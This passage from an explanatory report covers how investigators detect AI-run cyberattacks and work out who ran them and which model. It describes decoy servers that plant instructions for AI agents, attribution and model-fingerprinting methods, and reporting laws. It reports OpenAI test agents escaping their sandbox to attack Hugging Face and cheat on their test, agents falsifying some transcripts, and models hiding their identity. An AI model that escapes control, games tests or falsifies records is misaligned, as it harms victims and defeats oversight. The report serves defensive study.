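| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. If AI agents become common among intruders, the same detector's positive results will become much more reliable, even if the detector itself doesn't improve.

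Investigators can also look for a second kind of evidence. If a second detector with the same error rates flags the same intrusion, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the chance that AI ran the attack rises from 9% to 90%. Real detectors' mistakes probably aren't independent, since an unusually clever script could trigger both.

Even a correct alert doesn't show whether the model was open-weight or closed. The signs on a victim's network come from what the agent does, and an agent can do the same things with either kind of model. If half of the AI-run intrusions in the example used open-weight models, only about 4% of the alerts would be for intrusions that used one.

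### Decoys that AI agents give themselves away to

Security researchers have long set up honeypots, which are fake systems built only to attract attackers. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost every visitor is worth studying, whereas an ordinary company has to pick out an intruder among thousands of legitimate users.

Reworr and Volkov (2024) adapted the idea to AI in *LLM Agent Honeypot* by putting instructions in the text that a visitor sees after connecting to a fake server. Sysdig later did much the same on the server that the JADEPUFFER agent attacked. A simple script won't follow the instructions, but a curious person might, so the researchers also measured reaction times. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed longer to read and type. Reaction time alone wouldn't have identified AI agents, because most ordinary bots were just as fast.

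In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents, or roughly one per million attempts. At least one of the eight was probably human, since it often waited more than ten seconds between commands. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would have raised about 81,000 false alarms over the same attempts.

Those results date from January 2025 and are weak evidence of how common agents are now. They also covered only one kind of server, and Reworr and Volkov warned that attackers who go after well-protected targets might never have encountered it. More recently, daily.dev, a news site for programmers, summarised an experiment in which a single decoy was visited within hours by an apparent AI agent that made 58 requests in 19 minutes. One visit isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it would have been surprising if agents were still as rare as they were in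 the earlier study.

Planted instructions work less well on the newest models, which developers train to ignore them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, found them generally unreliable against the best models and built decoys that work differently. To get the bait, such as a set of passwords, a visitor must first complete what looks like normal paperwork, and an AI agent's answers give clues about which model it uses. In tests with 15 models, the decoys identified the right one about 90% of the time.

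The 90% figure measures how often the tests correctly identified which AI agent was visiting, not how often they detected that a visitor was an AI agent, since every visitor was one. It doesn't show how often the decoys would mistake a person or a script for an agent, and the researchers haven't reported how the decoys perform against real criminals.

A decoy is more informative if the attacker stays longer. *Honeyval* (2026) compares decoys that follow fixed rules with decoys that use a language model to invent realistic replies. Most of the AI agents attacking them spent significantly longer on the language-model decoys and recognised them as fake less often. These decoys were also usually cheaper to run than the agents. A network of them could show whether AI attacks are becoming more common, but it would reveal little about an attacker who targets one hospital and never encounters a decoy.

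### Captured files and seized machines

The clearest evidence comes from the attacker's own files. A log of an agent's session can contain the instructions, the model's name, and every command and its result. A complete log leaves little doubt about what happened. But investigators have mostly obtained such files because attackers were careless, as in the knaithe and Thai cases, and nobody knows how many careful attackers they miss.

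Police can get the same material by seizing a computer. A large open-weight model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and its files are published, so an examiner can compare the files on the computer with the originals. Only saved conversations would show what the owner used the model for. This kind of examination has no published error rate, and it can begin only once the police have a suspect.

Sometimes the model is on the victim's computers instead, as Google suspects in the UNC6508 case. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests a program that finds AI agents employees have installed on company machines without permission. Network monitoring failed to detect models running locally, because they don't need to contact an outside service. The program found them from the software components they had loaded and the connections they had opened within the machine. Similar traces might reveal an intruder's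 model.

The program raised no false alarms in nine harmless test cases, though an earlier version had mistaken a developer's ordinary settings for an AI agent. Nine cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 34%. A company with 10,000 computers would want a far more precise estimate before acting on the program's findings.

### DNA orders and outbreaks

If a terrorist ran an open-weight model on his own computer to plan a biological attack, no one else would have a record of the conversation. Others might notice when he tried to obtain materials. Many companies that make DNA to order check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. In a test that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2025, upgraded screening programs still missed about 3% of the sequences judged most likely to be dangerous. The overall miss rate is higher,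 because some companies don't screen at all.

Nobody can tell from a suspicious order whether the buyer used AI. A scientist with a textbook, a novice with a chatbot, and a legitimate laboratory working on a vaccine might all place the same order.

Disease surveillance comes later still. Doctors, laboratories and sewage monitoring can reveal an unusual outbreak, but not necessarily that someone caused it. In 1984 members of a religious cult in Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning by contaminating restaurant salad bars. Health officials found the outbreak quickly but blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned it was deliberate a year later, after the cult's leader accused some of his followers. If the cult had used software to help, identifying which software would have been even harder than recognizing the attack.

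### The outages of November 2026

People can also wrongly conclude that AI was involved. In mid-November 2026, a series of failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's communications breakdown grounded aircraft for hours. Nield (2026), in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'*, called that week the worst for major outages in 13 years.

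The outages appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that they were connected or that criminals had caused them. But people suspected AI, and some prepared for worse. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) described a "panic-buying spree", and *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that conspiracy theories spread on social media.

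A lack of evidence for an attack is not very reassuring by itself, since a careful attacker would try to leave none. Evidence of an ordinary cause is more reassuring. If a system fails just after an engineer changes it, the change is probably the cause, and engineers can often confirm this by reversing it.

AI may still have contributed indirectly to the outages. It is finding so many flaws that organisations have to install fixes in a hurry, and a rushed fix can break something. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) calls it "the scary part" that the outages weren't attacks. A count of "AI-related outages" could easily mix failures caused by defenders' repairs with attacks by criminals, and only the attacks would be evidence about the danger of open-weight models.

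One real cyberattack occurred that month, on an unclassified CIA system. Grantham-Philips and colleagues mention it alongside the outages but report nothing to suggest that the two were connected or that the attackers used AI.

### What the law requires anyone to report

Whether the authorities learn that a model was involved depends partly on who has to report it. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, even if they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days after developers learn that their model was involved, depending on the harm.

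The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that it was involved in an attack. De Gregorio objected in 2025 that the monitoring provisions in a draft of the code don't address what happens once a model's weights are public. The final version acknowledges this difficulty and, as Özcan and colleagues explain, encourages developers of such models to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on them.

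California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it may not apply to every maker of a capable open-weight model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An attack by an outsider would generally count only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or destroyed more than $1 billion in property. In a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The 2025 Claude campaign would have fallen far short of these requirements, and so would every attack known to have involved an open-weight model.

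A 2022 US law, CIRCIA, requires operators of critical infrastructure that suffer a substantial cyber incident to report it to the cyber security agency CISA within 72 hours, and to report any ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and the agency had postponed that rule to May 2026. Under the law, victims have to describe the techniques used and anything they know about the attacker, but they aren't specifically required to say whether AI was involved.

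The records and duties differ by route.

| Route | Records it leaves | Who has to report an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Account, payment and, if kept, every request and answer | The developer, under the EU AI Act or SB 53, if the model and the harm are serious enough |
| Another host | The same kinds of record, but held by the host | The developer, if it finds out; neither AI law ordinarily requires a host to report misuse |
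| Rented computers | Account, payment, hours of use and traffic; ordinarily no requests | The developer, if it finds out; neither AI law ordinarily requires the cloud company to report misuse |
| One's own hardware | Only what the user keeps on the machine | The developer, if it finds out |
| Any route, at the victim's end | Logs of the intruder's actions, if the victim keeps them | Critical infrastructure operators in the US, once CISA's rule applies |

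A hospital attacked with a privately run model would have logs of the attack but no reliable way to identify the model. The model's developer, who would know it well, might learn of the attack only from the news. The law would not require either of them to report that an open-weight model was involved.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that power companies and other critical operators require every AI agent that connects to their systems to present a credential they can verify, and log what it does there. This would work wherever the model was running, because the operator would do the checking. But most of the records would be of legitimate agents. To catch an agent that arrived without a credential, the operator would still have to recognise that it was an agent, which would produce false alarms.

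## How would investigators find out who was responsible?

Given enough time, investigators can often work out who carried out a serious cyberattack, even without knowing which software the attackers used. If the attackers used an open-weight model, some evidence becomes less useful, mainly the clues in their code and writing. Using a model does much less to hide the servers, payments and people behind the attack.

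### From machine to person to sponsor

Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe this work in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, which draws on interviews with investigators in governments and security firms. They argue that investigators reduce their uncertainty gradually by answering technical, operational and strategic questions, and they reject the common idea that a case is either solved or unsolved. Technical questions concern how the intruders got in and what they did. Operational questions concern the attackers' methods and resources, and whether the break-in belongs to a longer campaign. Strategic questions concern who was ultimately responsible and why they did it.

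The answers usually become less certain in that order. Log files can show how an intruder got in, but Rid and Buchanan write that "exploit code rarely reveals motivation". An investigator might be almost certain which servers the attackers used, fairly confident which group rented them, and unsure whether a government was paying. Rid and Buchanan want public reports to include these degrees of confidence.

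In one of their examples, the evidence leads all the way from a machine to a sponsor. In 2014 a researcher at CrowdStrike noticed the nickname "cpyy" in a series of break-ins. Registration records connected the nickname to a man whose online photo album had a folder called "office". The pictures in it showed military hats and a building that the researcher matched to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, though they note that some security firms are sceptical of research into hackers' online identities.

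Governments can investigate further than companies because they have informants, intercepted messages and satellites. In 1998 American officials discovered that foreign spies had broken into military and research networks, in a campaign they called Moonlight Maze. Investigators checked old overhead images of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had installed new communications equipment. This wider intelligence, rather than the traces on the hacked computers, let them attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

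Few attacks get that much attention. Taiwan's government networks faced 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025, too many to investigate individually. Rid and Buchanan observe that the effort put into finding a culprit depends largely on how much damage the attack caused. If open-weight models make small attacks more common, more attackers will probably escape identification. Several governments would still put their full effort into finding whoever caused a major incident.

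### Which clues become less reliable?

Most of the examples below come from Rid and Buchanan, who wrote before language models could program. The last column is about what happens when a widely available model writes an attacker's code and text.

| Clue | How it has helped | Effect of a widely available model |
|---|---|---|
| Code and tools | Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, shared rare code with the spying program Duqu, so the same people probably wrote both | Much weaker, because a model can rewrite or replace tools between attacks |
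| Language | Slang in the Careto spying program suggested native Spanish speakers | Weaker, because a model can write fluently in many languages |
| Working hours | A Chinese army unit's hackers switched off their servers' activity at lunch and at weekends | Weaker if agents work round the clock, though people still give the orders |
| Skill and preparation | Testing Stuxnet required the kind of centrifuge Iran was using | Weaker for skill, unchanged for equipment and inside knowledge |
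| Servers and domains | US prosecutors cited the army unit's use of domain names | Mostly unchanged, though attackers can set up new servers faster |
| Targets | One program searched victims' files for "NATO", which suggests spying | Mostly unchanged |
| Money | Payments can connect a new theft to earlier ones | Mostly unchanged |
| Informants and intercepts | People reveal what their colleagues did | Unchanged |

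Investigators can sometimes recognise a programmer by habits in the code, such as how they name things and space their lines. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) notes that this works less well after someone reformats or disguises the code. If a model wrote the code, the style may point to the model rather than the hacker. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites an experiment that distinguished the code of five models with 94.5% accuracy, but it treats identifying the hacker as a separate task.

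Open-weight models may hinder investigators most by making an attacker's skill a less useful clue to their identity. Investigators have often ruled out nearly everyone by arguing that only a few governments could have mounted an attack. That argument gets weaker as downloadable models provide more of the necessary skill. It still holds when an attack needed something a model can't supply, such as centrifuges to practise on.

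Tracing money and recruiting informants depend on people, so these methods should still work well against attackers who use AI. In February 2025, the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit five days after the theft. Private analysts had already matched some of the thieves' payment addresses to earlier North Korean thefts. People often become informants after a mistake exposes them. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to switch on the service that hid his internet address. After the FBI caught him, he helped it catch other hackers.

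AI agents also make mistakes, as knaithe's did when it put his files online. But they can put more machines between investigators and the people directing the agents. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where a data leak revealed that about 17,000 people controlled nearly 90 agents each.

### One model, five disguises

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI model could pass for a state hacking group. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the public profiles of five groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean) and had it imitate each one in four simulated break-ins.

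All 20 attacks began with the same basic techniques, whichever group the model was imitating, so a defender who saw only the early stages could not have told the groups apart. Differences appeared later, mainly in the ten attacks on a company network, where the model got far enough to show them. In eight of those ten, the model also came up with the same trick, which appears in none of the groups' profiles.

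In the company network, between 55% and 80% of the techniques the model used appeared in the official profile of the group it was imitating. The share was lowest for the North Korean imitation and highest for one of the Russian ones. Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with a capable model can now plausibly impersonate a state.

The percentages are weaker evidence for that than they look, because state groups share many techniques. An imitation of the North Korean group might also match much of a Russian group's profile. The researchers say the attacks are hard to attribute "not because the emulation is too good, but because it is too generic", which means the attacks conceal the culprit without incriminating anyone else.

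The simulations also lacked much of the evidence investigators would have in a real case. The model used no custom malware, and a six-hour exercise has no payments to trace or months-long record of the attacker's working hours. The researchers used a closed model, but an attacker could privately give the same public profiles to an open-weight one.

A real group that relied heavily on AI left much more evidence behind. Hassan Nejad's *GREYVIBE* describes hackers whom the security firm WithSecure has watched attack Ukrainian targets since at least August 2025. They used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and an image generator, apparently at most stages of their work. Hassan Nejad thinks AI may have helped them avoid reusing old code that could link them to earlier attacks. WithSecure has not definitively tied them to any known group.

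Still, the hackers wrote comments in Russian, set their machines to Moscow time and kept Moscow working hours for months. Someone could fake all of this, but keeping false hours for that long takes discipline, and these hackers were careless. One of their programs, probably written with AI's help, had design flaws that let WithSecure watch the operation for a long time.

Hassan Nejad is highly confident that the group's activities suit Russian state interests and moderately confident that it has ties to cybercriminals. He can't say whether the state employs the hackers, directs them or merely benefits from their work. The investigation therefore did not establish whether the state sponsored the group, and many investigations had the same problem before hackers had AI.

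More careful hackers would leave less evidence. Lawfare describes an espionage group called SilkParasite, which uses AI to support its work and regularly changes its servers, encryption keys and file names between deployments. Investigators then find it harder to connect one attack with the next.

How much the loss of a clue matters depends on what other evidence there is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators start with a 10% suspicion of a particular group, which means odds of 1 to 9. Each independent clue multiplies those odds by how much likelier the clue would be if the group were guilty. If the code multiplies them by 10, the working hours by 3 and the servers by 20, the odds become:

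*(1 ÷ 9) × 10 × 3 × 20 = 600 to 9, or a probability of 98.5%*

If a model wrote the code and its style no longer helps identify the group, the odds fall to 60 to 9, a probability of 87%. If the group also used new servers, the only remaining clue is its working hours, and the probability falls to 25%. So AI-written code alone weakens a strong case only to a limited extent, but a group that also changes everything else investigators could recognize might avoid being identified. The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent, which they aren't if one person planted them all.

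### Are attacks with Chinese models harder to punish?

In *Dark models*, Kang Lee (2026) argues that cyberattacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than those using models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Lee works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Like TeamT5, he thinks low cost and weak safeguards attract hackers to Chinese models. He also says the companies behind these models don't report criminal use, so the authorities miss attacks, and hackers carry on with little fear of punishment.

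The argument is strongest on early warning. As Just Security notes, Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign only because the hackers used a closed model. A company's account and payment records might also help identify a hacker, but American investigators would struggle to get them from a company in China.

But that problem arises only when hackers use the Chinese company's own service. If they run the model privately, its developer has nothing to report, whatever its nationality. The corporate silence Lee complains about and the problem of published weights therefore need different remedies.

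Lee also discusses a case that tests how much investigators need an AI company's help. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced it had seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY, employed by a company in Nanjing, had built and run the platforms. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate.

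QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and broke into them automatically. On one day in 2024, part of the system processed more than two million scanning and break-in tasks, according to The Bureau. QTRouter passed the hackers' traffic through the captured devices, so an attack directed from China could seem to come from near its victim.

Investigators traced the group despite that disguise. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that they began studying QTFY's infrastructure in 2018 and, after hackers tried to break into NASA in 2019, traced the internet addresses to locations and email addresses in China. Both platforms had the seized domains written into their code and could not work without them. According to the Justice Department's affidavit, the main users were China's Ministry of State Security and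 the Chinese army.

The investigators used ordinary methods and didn't depend on a report from any AI company. If QTFY had used an open-weight model to write QScan, the investigators could still have followed the same addresses, emails and domains.

The case rebuts only part of Lee's argument. The investigation took eight years, during which the group broke into Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. Investigators could follow QTFY for so long partly because it kept using the same platforms. Hackers who run AI agents for four days, as in the Taiwan intrusion, and then abandon their servers would leave a much shorter trail. For the Taiwan intrusion, CPO Magazine's *Autonomous AI Cyber Attack on Taiwan Linked to Suspected Chinese Hackers* cites Chinese text in the files as the clue to the operators' location, and no one has formally attributed the attack.

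QTFY sold other operators access to its platform, and some of its customers were outside the Chinese government. Knowing who built the platform therefore doesn't establish who used it on a particular day or who ordered an attack.

Seizing domains stops the platforms but doesn't put anyone in prison. Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026) reports that Beijing denied the accusations. Beijing is unlikely to hand over people who worked for its own agencies. The United States had trouble punishing hackers in China long before those hackers had DeepSeek.

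### The anthrax letters

A biological attack leaves physical evidence that an AI model can't erase, but tracing that evidence to a person can take years. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, more than eight years later.

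Scientists soon recognised the spores as a strain that laboratories used for research, which narrowed the search. But samples of this strain from different laboratories were almost identical. Microbiologists then noticed that a few of the colonies they grew from the spores in the letters looked unusual. They found the mutations responsible and developed tests for four of them. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples from laboratories and had them tested. Eight contained all four mutations, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask at an army research institute in Maryland.

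The flask, like an internet address, identified a place but not a person, because more than a hundred people had had access to it or to material from it. The FBI used ordinary evidence, including laboratory access records and emails, to identify a suspect. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

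The FBI had earlier pursued the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest" in 2002. The government later cleared him and agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the laboratory work at the FBI's request. They reported in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results supported a link to the flask but did not prove one. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not explored that possibility rigorously enough. The Academies did not judge whether Ivins was guilty.

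Reading a microbe's whole genome is now far cheaper and faster, so the laboratory work would probably take much less time today. Faster laboratory work would do little to shorten the search for a person among everyone with access to a flask.

### Can engineered DNA identify its designer?

The spores in the letters had not been genetically engineered. Altering a microbe's DNA involves many small design choices, which may be as distinctive as a programmer's habits. In 2018 Alec Nielsen and Christopher Voigt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network to identify which laboratory had made a DNA design, using designs that laboratories had deposited in a shared collection. When they tested it on designs left out of the training, its top prediction was correct 48% of the time, and the right laboratory was among its top ten 70% of the time. The winners of a public competition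 in 2020 raised those figures to roughly 80% and 95%.

These numbers apply only to laboratories in the collection. A terrorist cell that has never deposited a design won't be on the list, and if it copied a published one, the software might identify the innocent laboratory that made the original. The method may be more useful for ruling laboratories out. It can't help if the attackers use a natural microbe without modifying it. AI design tools could also make the DNA that different people design look more alike, as they do with code, though that is a guess.

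### Blaming the wrong country

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military networks. The timing and apparent skill of the attack led some officials to suspect Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them. In 2001, some news reports also wrongly linked the anthrax letters to Iraq. The letters carried Islamist slogans, which were a disguise if the FBI was right that Ivins sent them.

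Attackers can also plant false technical evidence. In 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and some of its code pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, showed that this clue was forged. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Forging the clue took expertise, some of which an AI model could now supply.

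Governments are most likely to make such errors when they are in a hurry or already suspect a particular enemy. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than an investigation, and that analysts may interpret evidence to fit their expectations. Both dangers would be severe after a major incident.

Waiting for certainty also has drawbacks. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that visible action often stalls when governments can't agree on whom to blame publicly. It points out that the UK already disrupts criminals' infrastructure based on secret intelligence, without naming anyone.

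Governments can match the response to the strength of the evidence. A hospital can block a hostile server without knowing who owns it. Sanctions need much stronger evidence, and a military strike needs even more. If investigators were 87% sure, as in the example with AI-written code, about one retaliation in eight would fall on someone innocent.

### The model's maker and its user

Investigators could identify the model correctly and still blame the wrong country. The hackers behind LameHug, who were probably Russian, attacked Ukraine using a Chinese model through an American host. Anyone who assumed that the attackers came from the same country as the model would have blamed China. Similarly, Boko Haram's use of DeepSeek is not evidence of the Chinese government's views on Nigeria.

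International law has a stricter test. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private group's act generally counts as a state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled the group, or later adopted the act as its own. Letting a company publish a general-purpose model does not meet that test. The WannaCry attack used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had built and lost. The agency deserved criticism for losing it, but North Korea was responsible for the attack.

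A developer can likewise be at fault without being the attacker's accomplice. It is responsible for its own decisions, such as how thoroughly it tested the model before release and whether it ignored warnings. If the attacker used the developer's own service, investigators can also fairly ask why the developer didn't stop him. Otherwise, any blame has to rest on its decision to publish the weights.

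## How would investigators establish which model was used and whether it mattered?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions, a far fuller record than most victims get, but couldn't tell which model the agents used. It found out a week after the attack ended, when it exchanged information with another company about stolen credentials.

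### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes agents that got in through the software that processes uploaded datasets, then spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. The company's AI tools had flagged the unusual activity. When commercial models refused to do much of the analysis, staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days.

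Hugging Face could see that AI agents had attacked it, but wrote that it did not know whether they used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". They used neither. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of its own closed models with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped from the test environment, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face in search of material that would help them cheat on the test.

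The two companies' statements give this timeline.

| July 2026 | Event | What Hugging Face knew about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | OpenAI's agents reach the internet | Nothing |
| 9–13 | They attack Hugging Face, with the most serious break-ins from the 11th | AI agents, model unknown |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | Still unknown |
| 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected | Still unknown |
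| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its research systems, with no sign yet of a link | Still unknown |
| 20 | The companies discover that they are investigating the same attack | OpenAI's models |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model |
| 28 | OpenAI describes the unreleased model as an internal research prototype | The same two models |

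The discovery on 20 July came from Hugging Face credentials and had little to do with the models themselves. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found these credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had stolen them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

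OpenAI made the result public the next day. OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks it would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For four days after the announcement, nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out a Chinese company's model.

### Asking every developer to check

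If the victim of an attack supplies a stolen password, an odd file name or a piece of the attackers' code, the developer of a closed model can search its stored requests and answers for the same text. A match is very strong evidence that the attackers used that model. If every developer of a capable closed model searches and finds nothing, a privately run open-weight model becomes the most likely explanation.

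Identifying the model by elimination depends on every company searching properly and reporting what it finds. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't keep their requests, so it can't search them. A company may also be slow to admit that its model was used in a crime, and investigators can't easily compel a foreign company to search.

In the Hugging Face case, investigators relying on elimination could have blamed an open-weight model for an attack by closed ones if no company had found a match. If they had asked all the closed developers on 18 July whether their models were responsible, OpenAI might well have searched its customers' accounts and found nothing, because the agents were part of its own research and ran without the safeguards it uses for customers. On 27 June, its staff had already traced suspicious scanning inside its systems to the same kind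 of test, and they had decided that the test could continue.

The value of a search that finds nothing depends on how reliably the developers would have found something. Suppose investigators start out thinking that a closed model and a privately run open-weight model are equally likely. If the developers would detect and report an attack with a closed model 90% of the time, their finding nothing raises the probability of the open-weight model to:

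*50 ÷ (50 + 50 × 10%) = 91%*

If they would detect and report only half of such attacks, it rises to 67%. Both figures leave out other possibilities, such as an open-weight model running on a host that keeps no records, or a closed model with stolen weights.

Even a developer's own logs can contain errors. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI had given the investigators more than a thousand transcripts, enough to reconstruct most of what happened. Around 700 agents took part in the attack, and most of the activity came from the prototype.

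### What the traces reveal

Without help from a developer, investigators have to work from whatever evidence they can get. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) sorts methods of identifying a model by the access they require. Some require the model's weights, while others require only the ability to query it. A victim usually has only the traces the agent left behind.

The decoys built by Pasquini and colleagues are designed for this situation. They identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, but mostly because the agents entered their own names when a form required one. With writing style alone, accuracy fell to between 36% and 54%. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so style is useful evidence but not reliable enough to identify the model by itself.

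The style test uses a program that counts strings of two to five characters in the agent's text, giving more weight to the rarer ones. It then picks the known model whose average profile is closest. Across the team's tests, style alone was enough to identify Grok-4.6 in 81% of runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21%.

A model name in an agent's traffic may be wrong. Agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, and 13 of the 15 models falsely identified themselves at some point as the same retired version of Claude. The researchers suggest that such names are common in training data. An investigator who found "Claude" in a log and blamed Anthropic could easily be wrong. The researchers improved their results by ignoring names on a list of common false answers and taking the first plausible name that remained.

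The researchers also told six models to hide their identity. The share of runs in which a model gave its correct name fell from 95% to 8%, but the program's accuracy at identifying models by their style fell only from 81% to 77%. That accuracy was higher than in the main test, probably because the program had already seen these models doing the same kind of task.

All this requires the victim to have set up a decoy before the attack. A hospital's ordinary logs will mostly contain commands and little prose. Pasquini and colleagues cite an earlier study that identified the correct model family from typed commands in 98% of sessions, but it covered only seven models, one from each family, in a single exercise.

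Studies of other kinds of trace have produced similarly high scores. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) used records of how agents clicked and moved around web pages to tell 14 models apart, scoring up to 96% on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications. For program code, *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* reports over 95% accuracy in telling apart five models from OpenAI's GPT family. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) assembled 32,000 programs by eight models for the same purpose. Attackers often leave code on a victim's computers, so investigators can try this method without seizing the attackers' own machines. But each program in these collections came straight from one model, and real attack code may combine several models' output with human edits and copied material.

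High scores on a fixed list of models are also weak evidence of how well a method would handle a model that isn't on the list. A program that has to choose among 15 models will choose one of them even if the attacker used a sixteenth. Some methods can report that no listed model matches, but they still can't identify an unlisted one. OpenAI's prototype could not have been on any outsider's list, because OpenAI had never released it. A fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model poses a milder version of the same problem, since the extra training may have changed its style.

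### From a clue to a probability

Suppose investigators have narrowed an attack down to five models and think each equally likely, which gives each a probability of 20%. They then find a trace that is four times as likely to come from one of these models as from any of the others. The probability for that model becomes:

*(4 × 20%) ÷ (4 × 20% + 80%) = 50%*

The 80% is the combined starting probability of the other four. So after one clue that sounds strong, the investigators still have an even chance of being wrong. A second clue of the same strength would raise the probability that they are right to 80%, and a third would raise it to 94%. These figures assume that the clues are independent, and clues from a single session often aren't.

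The result is weaker still if the attacker might have used a model that isn't among the five. If investigators give that possibility a 50% chance, each listed model starts at 10%, and the same trace raises the favoured one to only 31%. (This assumes that an unlisted model would be as likely to leave the trace as the four less favoured ones.)

Identifying the model also doesn't show whether the attacker downloaded it or, like the hacker knaithe, used the developer's own service. Only traffic records, payments or the attacker's files are likely to show that.

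### When investigators have the model itself

Police who seize an unmodified open-weight model can match its files to the published ones, but modified copies are harder to identify. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face don't state which model they came from.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights much less than training from scratch does, so a fine-tuned copy still resembles its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's program samples weights from the same positions in two models and compares them. They tested 15 public models against eight possible parents. The program identified the correct parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the eight, and made no false matches among the 107 unrelated pairs. With so few tests, the true success rate could be as low as 75%, and the false-match rate as high as 3.4%.

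An attacker might also try to disguise a copy of a model. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test that could still link disguised models to the models they came from. It also distinguished descendants from models that had only learned to imitate another model's answers. This distinction matters for assigning responsibility, because an imitator may behave much like a model whose developer never published its weights. But the paper's main benchmarks used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and other models of modest size.

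Some tests trace a model's origin by questioning it while it is running. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) compares the probabilities that models assign to possible answers before and after small changes to a question. This method identified the direct parent of all 22 modified models from 19 candidates. *Stemma* (2026) tests a related approach on models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The open-weight models that are best at hacking are far larger, and it's unclear how well results from small models carry over to them.

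*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies the model behind an agent by giving the agent awkward inputs and observing how it recovers from the errors they cause. The method identified the model correctly 96% of the time, even when the agents were posing as other models. Investigators could use it on an agent found on a seized computer, but not on logs alone, because the method requires giving the agent new inputs.

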